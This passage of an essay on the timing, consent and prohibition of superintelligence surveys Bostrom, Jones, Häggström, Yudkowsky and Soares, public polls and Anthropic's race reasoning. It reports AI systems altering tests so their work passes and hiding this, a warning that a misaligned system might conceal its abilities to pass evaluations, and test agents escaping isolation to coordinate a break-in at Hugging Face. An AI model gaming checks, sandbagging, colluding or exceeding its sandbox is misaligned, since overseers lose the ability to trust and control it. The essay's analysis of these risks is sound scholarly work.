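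This is a good reply to the claim that old people's lives matter less, but it doesn't show that old people would want to gamble with everyone else's lives. Bostrom considers a grandfather who would prefer a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, and answers that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. They may not, because many grandparents would gladly give up their last few years to keep a child safe, and few would want the child to risk death for their benefit.

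### A short pause before deployment

In the simpler models, safety research makes steady progress. But Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they can study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like, and then to run out of easy discoveries. He therefore divides the time before deployment into stages.

In one of his scenarios, AGI becomes available in five years, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year before that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is 39 per cent after five years. Researchers then make very rapid progress for less than four months, which lowers the risk to 27 per cent, and fairly rapid progress for another year, which lowers it to 20 per cent. After that, the risk falls by only about one percentage point a year, which is too little to justify waiting longer in his model, so the best pause is about 1.3 years.

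If people could also choose when AGI arrives, their best choice under the same model would be to skip the first five years and go straight to the pause. They would launch after 1.3 years instead of 6.3, at a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly but take care in launching it.

In a further model, researchers decide when to launch by testing the system repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch early if the tests go well and continue working if the system keeps failing. In the scenario above, if the starting risk is also unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

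The advice to finish a system quickly depends on researchers being able to hold it safely while they study it, and on their tests being reliable. Häggström, commenting on a different claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might recognise its situation and conceal its abilities or aims. A dangerous system would then be most likely to pass the tests when its makers most needed them to work. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a high-risk system usually fails the tests.

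A pause could also go wrong for political reasons. Bostrom worries that pausing too early would make people less willing to pause later, that work might move to less scrupulous countries, or that a temporary halt might become permanent. Chips could also keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new authority and ends when they catch up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, shorter than most of the pauses his model recommends for risky systems, so the leader would need its rivals to stop too.

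### Jones on riches and survival

The economist Charles Jones reached much more cautious results in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) for AI that makes people richer without making them live longer. In his basic example, running the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A society can stop whenever it likes and keep the wealth it has gained.

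In Jones's model, each additional year of AI raises consumption in every later year by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The benefit and the risk balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a society in which it is worth about six times as much. As people get richer, they care less about additional consumption and more about staying alive, so the ratio rises until it reaches ten and they should stop using AI.

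How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Its people would become about 55 times richer, with a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, the society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and the total risk would be about 4 per cent. Both assumptions are within the range that economists take seriously.

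Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. Extra years of healthy life hold their value better than extra money, which matters much less to someone who already has a lot. The case for taking a large gamble therefore depends mostly on medicine. Someone who expected superintelligence to bring great wealth but only slightly longer lives should accept much less risk than Bostrom's main models allow.

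Bostrom agrees that the best wait could be much longer if effective treatments for ageing came without AGI. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. Most of them could then expect to live through a 50-year delay, during which researchers might make superintelligence very safe. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would bring such a change quickly, because new treatments need long trials. He may be right, but money spent on ageing research would still help the people in his model by saving some of them directly and letting the rest wait for a safer launch.

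### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want a launch sooner than most people do. Yet he calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. He accepts that a successful superintelligence could probably extend our lives enormously and that we should weigh the benefits as well as the dangers, but he objects to what Bostrom has left out.

Häggström's first complaint is that the paper ignores future generations, which he finds very strange because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about the distant future. Bostrom says he will leave the impersonal analysis to future work. Häggström calls this a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom say that he was only following the person-affecting view to see where it led. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, especially if we might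 die before the second is published.

Bostrom answered several similar objections on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress on a complicated question by examining one part at a time. He added that in practice governments care less about unborn people than about living ones, often leave the unborn large debts, and give little attention even to living foreigners.

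The defence of studying one view at a time is reasonable, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But as a commenter pointed out, Bostrom also states that surgery is the appropriate comparison, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. His point about governments is weaker, because a government that cares half as much about its citizens' grandchildren as about its citizens is still far from indifferent to whether those grandchildren exist.

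The same commenter also objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose that people in 1800 with 30 years left to live could have taken a potion with a 3 per cent chance of giving them all 1,400 more years and a 97 per cent chance of killing them all. Their life expectancy with the potion would have been 42 years, so by the first model they should have drunk it. Almost certainly, none of us would then exist. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can accept this, because we would not have been there to miss anything. Others will think the example shows that this view leaves out something important.

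Häggström's second complaint is that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks they would more likely find the question absurd. A defender of Bostrom could say that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström thinks that imposing the gamble on them for that reason would be unacceptable paternalism.

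He offers no survey to support his guess, and the evidence about people's wishes is mixed. A commenter in the forum discussion cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that most people do not immediately regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. Scheffler's argument suggests that many projects of people now alive depend on humanity continuing. If these people want humanity to continue, a person-affecting calculation that respected that preference would recommend more caution than Bostrom's, even if it gave no weight to future people for their own sake.

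When a commenter raised the same point, Bostrom replied that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had "(lamely) set aside". This is a large concession, since that wish may be one of the strongest preferences ordinary people have about superintelligence. He also suggested that AI could help people who want to live in a world they understand by explaining it to them.

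It is hard to combine the two views by adding them up. If all 8 billion people alive today gained 1,400 years, they would gain about 10^13 years of life. The 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's earlier calculation come to 10^18 years, about 90,000 times as many. Even if we counted a future year as worth only a ten-thousandth of a present one, the future lives would outweigh the present ones. Bostrom prefers the idea of a moral parliament, in which each view is like a party that has seats in proportion to how plausible we find it and can bargain with the others. The person-affecting party would mainly want to stop people from dying of old age, and the impersonal party would mainly want to prevent extinction. They could agree to spend heavily on narrower research into ageing while waiting longer to launch a superintelligence.

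## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and the demand for consent

Bostrom calculated when people should launch a superintelligence, but not who has the right to decide. Some of his critics want governments to prohibit it, at least for now. They argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that its builders are risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk, which could be wrong even if the outcome were good.

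### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the Wired cover story *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thought these technologies could be worse than nuclear weapons because they can copy themselves, so that one engineered virus can become billions. Singularity Weblog quotes his conclusion: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". He meant that people should limit the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

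The main objection to giving up whole fields of research was that it was completely unrealistic. Max More, who later wrote the proactionary principle, said so within weeks in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Kurzweil argued that it would take a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

Joy could cite a precedent, since the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and most countries later banned them by treaty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which was possible partly because the treaty provided for no inspectors. A prohibition on AI would need inspectors and something for them to inspect.

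### The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and nobody can reliably read a system's goals from the numbers that training produces.
2. A system that performs well in training may therefore want something its trainers never intended.
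3. A superintelligence with such wants would have other uses for the matter and energy that keep people alive.
4. People would lose a conflict with it.
5. Nobody would survive to correct the mistake, so the first attempt has to succeed.
6. Therefore nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the most likely result of building a superintelligence is "literally everybody on the planet dying". This is a little weaker than the title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents that result as certain.

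To support the second step, Soares cited AI systems that programmers had asked to solve a problem, but which instead changed the tests that checked the answer. Some users reported that when they complained, the AI apologised, then did it again and hid what it had done. Soares inferred that the AI knew, in some sense, what the users wanted and did something else. The book makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with drinks that contain no energy.

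These examples support the second step fairly well, but cheating on a test is very different from killing everyone, and the users caught the cheating. An optimist would expect engineers to keep finding such faults in weaker systems and to apply the lessons to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the lessons will carry over, because no earlier system will have been able to overpower people. The methods that kept those systems safe would get their first real test when failure was fatal. No one knows of a safe experiment that would settle this dispute.

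Their ban would prohibit anyone from running a large cluster of AI chips without monitoring by an international authority. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country kept building a dangerous data centre despite every diplomatic effort, the treaty powers would have to be ready to destroy it.

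Inspectors can count chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The ban on publishing is closer to Joy's proposal. It is harder to enforce because a researcher can carry an idea in her head.

The case for military enforcement also depends more on a high probability of extinction than the case for a ban does. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could still want a ban. But bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, and that risk might be worth taking only if the alternative were almost certain death for everyone.

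### Why some transhumanists want a stop

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to create superintelligence as soon as possible, believing that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. He later concluded that a mind can be highly intelligent without having good aims, a view Bostrom subsequently called the orthogonality thesis. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he now describes those years as a time before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". The writer Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for president in 2016 to promote the conquest of death, has also turned against building superintelligence.

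Yudkowsky changed his mind about facts more than values. He and Soares still hope for a transhumanist future, so their case for a ban doesn't depend on Leo's or Sandel's objections to surpassing humanity. When people argue against what they once hoped to build, that is some evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right, since Bostrom's emphasis has moved the other way.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people must choose between taking the benefits of superintelligence now and never having them. They say building superintelligence sooner would not save the people who die during a delay, because it "kills exactly the same people". In the meantime, they would speed up ordinary medical research and narrow medical AI. They also recommend brain preservation, which means storing a dead person's brain in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. They think this gives a dying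 person better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

Almost anything gives better odds than a rogue superintelligence, but a dying woman choosing between brain preservation and a launch can't know whether the superintelligence would be rogue. If preservation had a 10 per cent chance of saving her and a launch had a 5 per cent chance, she should choose preservation. If the launch had a 50 per cent chance and she cared about nobody else, she should prefer the launch. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so any figure for preservation is a guess. But if preservation fails, no one else dies, whereas a failed launch also kills healthy people who never asked for help. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families in such danger, or asked the families.

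### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand that someone should ask them is half of a shorter and more popular proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark heads, published a single sentence for people to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until two conditions hold:

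1. There is "broad scientific consensus" that people will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. More than 70,000 people have since signed, about 5,000 of them through a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists signatories who agree about little else. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed.

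The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" because it only requires adequate safety measures. This describes the first condition well. A company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the drug is safe, and few people would call that a ban on drugs. But the second condition goes further than Russell suggests, since patients don't vote on whether a regulator should approve a drug.

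The two conditions correspond to the two reasons for prohibition, and the prohibition stays in place until both are met. Even if every expert agreed that a design was safe, nobody could build it if most people still didn't want it. The first condition requires scientists to agree that people *will* build superintelligence safely, not merely that they could. A scientist who knew of a safe method might still doubt that companies in a race would use it.

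The signatories may also split if the conditions are ever close to being met. Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Moore calls creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be beyond our control. On his view, no scientific consensus could satisfy the first condition, so the prohibition would be permanent.

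### What the polls asked

Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples, such as scientific discoveries far beyond what human researchers could achieve, and said that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

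The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of these adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (30 per cent) or that people should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent were willing for companies to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, though only 5 per cent chose the latter.

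Tegmark turned that last figure into the claim that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This makes opposition sound broader than it was, because the 95 per cent includes the undecided and about 11 per cent who would leave development to ordinary business.

Support for a ban also depends on what the alternative is. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The ban on offer was temporary and would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results, with a margin of error of 4.2 points:

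| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they demonstrate that they can control it. Two differences between the questions may help explain why only 21 per cent preferred a ban to standards. The ban covered everything beyond today's systems, not only AI smarter than humans. The 82 per cent figure came from asking people whether they agreed with a single statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

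Later polls show a similar pattern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. One third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. At the end of the month, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

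Voters also support prohibition when it is part of a larger package. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, and ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for violations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, 2026). GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twice that many operations, so the pause would affect much more than superintelligence. In November both versions of the bill were still in committee.

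Together, the polls suggest that "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence doesn't exist in the United States. They don't show that Americans would insist on a prohibition if they could have strict regulation instead, and some company leaders now propose slowing down without prohibiting anything. The polls also covered only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

### Whose consent, and by what majority

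Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, but notes three differences: nobody knows the odds for the model, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk.

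An AI company could answer that its product does far more good than saving five minutes. Häggström agrees, but points out that eight billion lives are also far more than the four in the taxi. He also accepts that people can't avoid all risk. If a model had a one in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation, no one would need to worry, because crossing a street probably poses a greater risk to the world. A one in a million chance would mean 8,000 deaths on average, though he hesitates to rely on averages when the chance is tiny and the loss enormous.

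The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The bigger difficulty with a personal limit is that other people would bear the same risk, and Aaronson's neighbour may not accept any.

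Doctors ask each patient for informed consent, and a patient who says no doesn't have the operation. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for a project that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, one refusal among eight billion would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the progress that made people richer. If anything less than unanimity is enough, some people will bear the risk without having agreed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concludes that it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

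Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with well-informed voters and campaigns centred on AI risk. He later complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and said it was reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He conceded that requiring everyone's agreement would be a bit much.

But a majority can outvote people without getting their consent. If three of five passengers want the driver to jump the bridge, the other two may fairly demand to be let out first. Nobody can get out of the world, so a vote on superintelligence would be more like a vote on whether to go to war. It would give everyone an equal say in a danger they all face, which is better than leaving the decision to a company, but the losers would still have grounds for complaint.

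A "solid" majority also has to be defined as a number, and a higher threshold makes the default harder to change. Requiring two-thirds support to build superintelligence would let just over a third of humanity deny everyone its cures, while requiring two-thirds support for a ban would let the same share expose everyone to the danger. Häggström therefore needs a separate reason to make not building the default. One strong reason is that voters who say no can change their minds next year, while a failed launch can't be undone. This reason is weaker for people who will die before next year.

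No institution could hold such a world vote today. Americans did vote on the AI industry in the November 2026 elections, but on data centres rather than superintelligence. Landes reports about 45 local ballot measures, of which roughly 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

### Whether to build it at all

When AI companies ask the public for advice, they usually ask how a system should behave. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a November 2026 post on his site Obsolete, gives the example of about 1,000 Americans who helped revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic ran the exercise with a nonprofit but remained free to ignore the results. Lovely calls such exercises little more than disguised "market research", and argues that any legitimate democratic process would start with deciding whether to build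 the technology.

The order of the questions matters, because asking people how superintelligence should be built doesn't establish whether they want it built. A council that asks residents which trees to plant beside a new motorway hasn't asked whether they want the motorway. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to superintelligence either, although a company might argue that hundreds of millions of people have already chosen AI by using it. People who have never used a chatbot face the same risk.

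Lovely's claim that nobody would vote for AGI if given the chance is weaker. He asks whether any public would choose a technology designed to replace its labour, which is not a neutral question. In the poll by Bryson Gillette, 83 per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so a referendum that mentioned cures might go differently from one that mentioned jobs. The same respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, which suggests that many would rather delegate the decision than make it themselves. His case for seeking public consent still holds, because a public can choose to delegate only if somebody asks it, and a vote is worth holding even if the result is uncertain.

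### Three replies to the demand for consent

Most technologies, including the printing press and the car, never needed a referendum, and people would probably have missed many good inventions if every one had needed public approval. But people could judge the car by its results and then vote for governments that introduced speed limits and seat belts, and they couldn't do that after a fatal mistake with superintelligence.

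People have also voted on technologies they feared. In 1978, Austria held a referendum on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and the station never opened. The vote shows that a democracy can refuse a technology even after paying for it, but it is harder to argue that such a narrow result expressed the will of the whole country.

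The second reply is that refusing also imposes risks. After the vote against nuclear power, Austria built a coal-fired station nearby instead, and people breathed its smoke however they had voted. A ban on superintelligence would similarly affect patients who wanted it built despite the risk.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker adds that we endanger other people all the time. A commuter might run somebody over, and a person who catches an illness outdoors might start a pandemic. He concludes that an act's risk of killing other people doesn't by itself make it wrong, so people have to argue about the odds.

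He is right that consent can't be necessary for every risk, as Häggström's example of crossing a street also shows. But driving is a poor model for building superintelligence. At American accident rates, a 20-mile drive has roughly a one in four million chance of leading to a death. Nearly everyone gains from roads, and drivers need a licence from a government that voters can remove. Driving therefore looks like a case where people collectively consented to a shared risk, which supports asking for their consent to a much larger one.

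The point about refusal is harder to answer. A company that decides not to build superintelligence hardly needs patients' permission, because it leaves them no worse off, but a government that forbids everyone to build it does need some authority over the people it binds. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would bind countries that never signed it, under threat of attack. If it is wrong to gamble with people's lives without asking them, it is also troubling to bomb a country for breaking a rule it never accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that people don't need an attacker's permission to defend themselves, but whether that answer works again depends on how sure they can be of the danger.

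The third reply is that future people can't consent to either building superintelligence or banning it. People who might be born in 2150 can't agree to the risk of never existing, or to a ban that leaves them with diseases AI could have cured. Consent also poorly explains what would be lost if humanity died out, because people who never exist have no wishes to override. Anyone who thinks their absence would be a terrible loss needs the impersonal view or something like Jonas's duty that there be a humanity.

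But more than two billion people now alive are children, who can't vote either. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation that their small child needs, but they may not enter a healthy child in an equally dangerous experiment just because it might help a stranger. A child with an incurable illness might have good reason to want superintelligence soon, but a healthy one could wait decades for a safer attempt. If adults voted as guardians of all these children as well as for themselves, they would have to demand much better odds than many of them might accept for themselves alone.

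## Building AI while warning against it: Anthropic and the call to slow down

Some of the people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe are also building it. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and by the autumn of 2026 the two companies led the field. He expects AI to cure most major diseases, but he thinks a badly made system might take over the world. He defends building AI by arguing that the danger depends on who builds it and how, so someone who fears it may have a good reason to help build it.

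### What Amodei hopes for and what he fears

In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei described the good he wanted to achieve with AI systems that would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for weeks at a time, with millions of copies running at once. He thought they could fit 50 to 100 years of biological research into five or ten, and help poor countries catch up with rich ones. He also has personal reasons for haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

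Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers of advanced AI. He asks readers to imagine that a new country of 50 million geniuses has appeared. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it followed orders, terrorists could use it to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even if it traded peacefully, it might put enormous numbers of people out of work, or change the world too fast for societies to cope.

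Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power. He thinks it assumes that an AI pursues a single goal, whereas his researchers find that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text. But he accepts a weaker argument, that AI systems already do strange things nobody intended and that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that it is playing a video game it can win only by killing everyone else. This argument is harder to refute than Yudkowsky's because it needs no theory about what every powerful AI would want, but it also gives less idea of how likely a disaster is.

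In the same essay he called humanity's passage through these dangers "inevitable". He thought then that nobody could stop AI or even slow it down much. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

### If someone will build it anyway

The argument for taking part runs roughly as follows:

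1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not any particular company joins in.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how its builders behave.
3. A careful company can make its own systems safer and lead its rivals to copy its methods.
4. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by speeding everyone up.
5. Careful people should therefore build it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the third premise the "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

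The first premise alone doesn't excuse a company, just as it wouldn't excuse a burglar. But Amodei also thinks the other builders would do the job worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone more eager will take the job and advance the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility we each have for our own actions, and how it would affect George to spend his life on work he thinks is wrong.

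Amodei differs from George in two ways. He thinks the project could be wonderful, so he isn't betraying his values by working on it. But George would do some good just by working slowly, while Anthropic tries to lead. The excuse that a worse person would otherwise have the job is much better for someone who works more slowly than that person would than for someone who works faster.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on quantities that nobody has measured for Anthropic. Suppose the risk of disaster would be 20 per cent without the careful company. If it joins, it has a 40 per cent chance of building powerful AI first, and its own system would carry a 10 per cent risk, so the overall risk falls to 16 per cent. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for testing and raises every company's risk by a quarter, the careful company's risk becomes 12.5 per cent and its rivals'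 25, which brings the overall risk back to 20. If the rivals also copied enough of its methods to cut their risk to 15 per cent, the overall risk would be 14.

### Does Anthropic speed up the race?

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the Race to the Top works best for the leader. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to lead.

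Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a rush to develop AI anyway. This supports Amodei's view that one company's restraint achieves little, though it doesn't show that Anthropic had to join the rush afterwards.

The best outside evidence of the company's current speed comes from METR, whose researchers examined its internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, Anthropic would make only about 1.2 years' progress a year without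 AI's help.

METR put little weight on the more dramatic claims. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But these estimates came from casual Slack polls, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for experiments to finish. Staff still used AI mainly as an assistant.

METR's figures measure how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how much it speeds up its rivals. Anthropic can keep its research methods secret, but rivals see its products and compete for the same customers. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would move at exactly the same speed if Anthropic, its main competitor, didn't exist.

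### The race as a game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask when racing is in a country's own interest. They start with the view, held by people who favour racing, that the winner could dominate everyone else. Each side can race or refrain. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
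| You refrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If your rival refrains, you get 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If your rival races, you get 2 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing is therefore better for you whatever your rival does, and the same is true for your rival. In this prisoner's dilemma, you both race and get 2 each, though you would each have got 3 if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next arrives. They lower the winner's payoff from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring domination, especially if the loser can steal the winner's model. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries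 that cooperate can share safety research and check on each other.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You refrain | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still the best choice if your rival races, but if your rival refrains, you now do better by refraining too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could catch a hare alone. Your best choice depends on how far you trust the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but if we took the numbers literally, refraining would be the better choice if you thought your rival had more than a one in three chance of refraining too.

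The final change matters most. With only the first two, refraining does no better than racing if your rival refrains and worse if your rival races, so a sensible player would still race. The argument works only if cooperation is worth more than winning alone, so someone who valued winning alone at 6 would be back in the prisoner's dilemma.

The case for restraint would be even stronger if human extinction were much worse than losing to a rival, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit in a footnote it might be. If mutual racing scored −2, refraining would be the better choice whatever your rival did, since losing scores 0. This fails if your restraint doesn't make disaster less likely, as in Tan's model, because losing might then score −2 as well.

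They don't say what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they think nobody is in that position. Racing can lead a rival to race when it otherwise wouldn't have. Tan is more pessimistic because he models a race already under way. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and a large enough danger makes cooperation stable. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that the race between countries had not begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI. In 2026 it is much harder to believe that the race between companies has not begun.

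### The break-in, the letter and the resignation

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

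Tan predicted that accidents short of extinction would not deter the racers, because the winner would still take everything. The break-in led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks, and Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But OpenAI then resumed the training, so Tan's prediction has held up fairly well.

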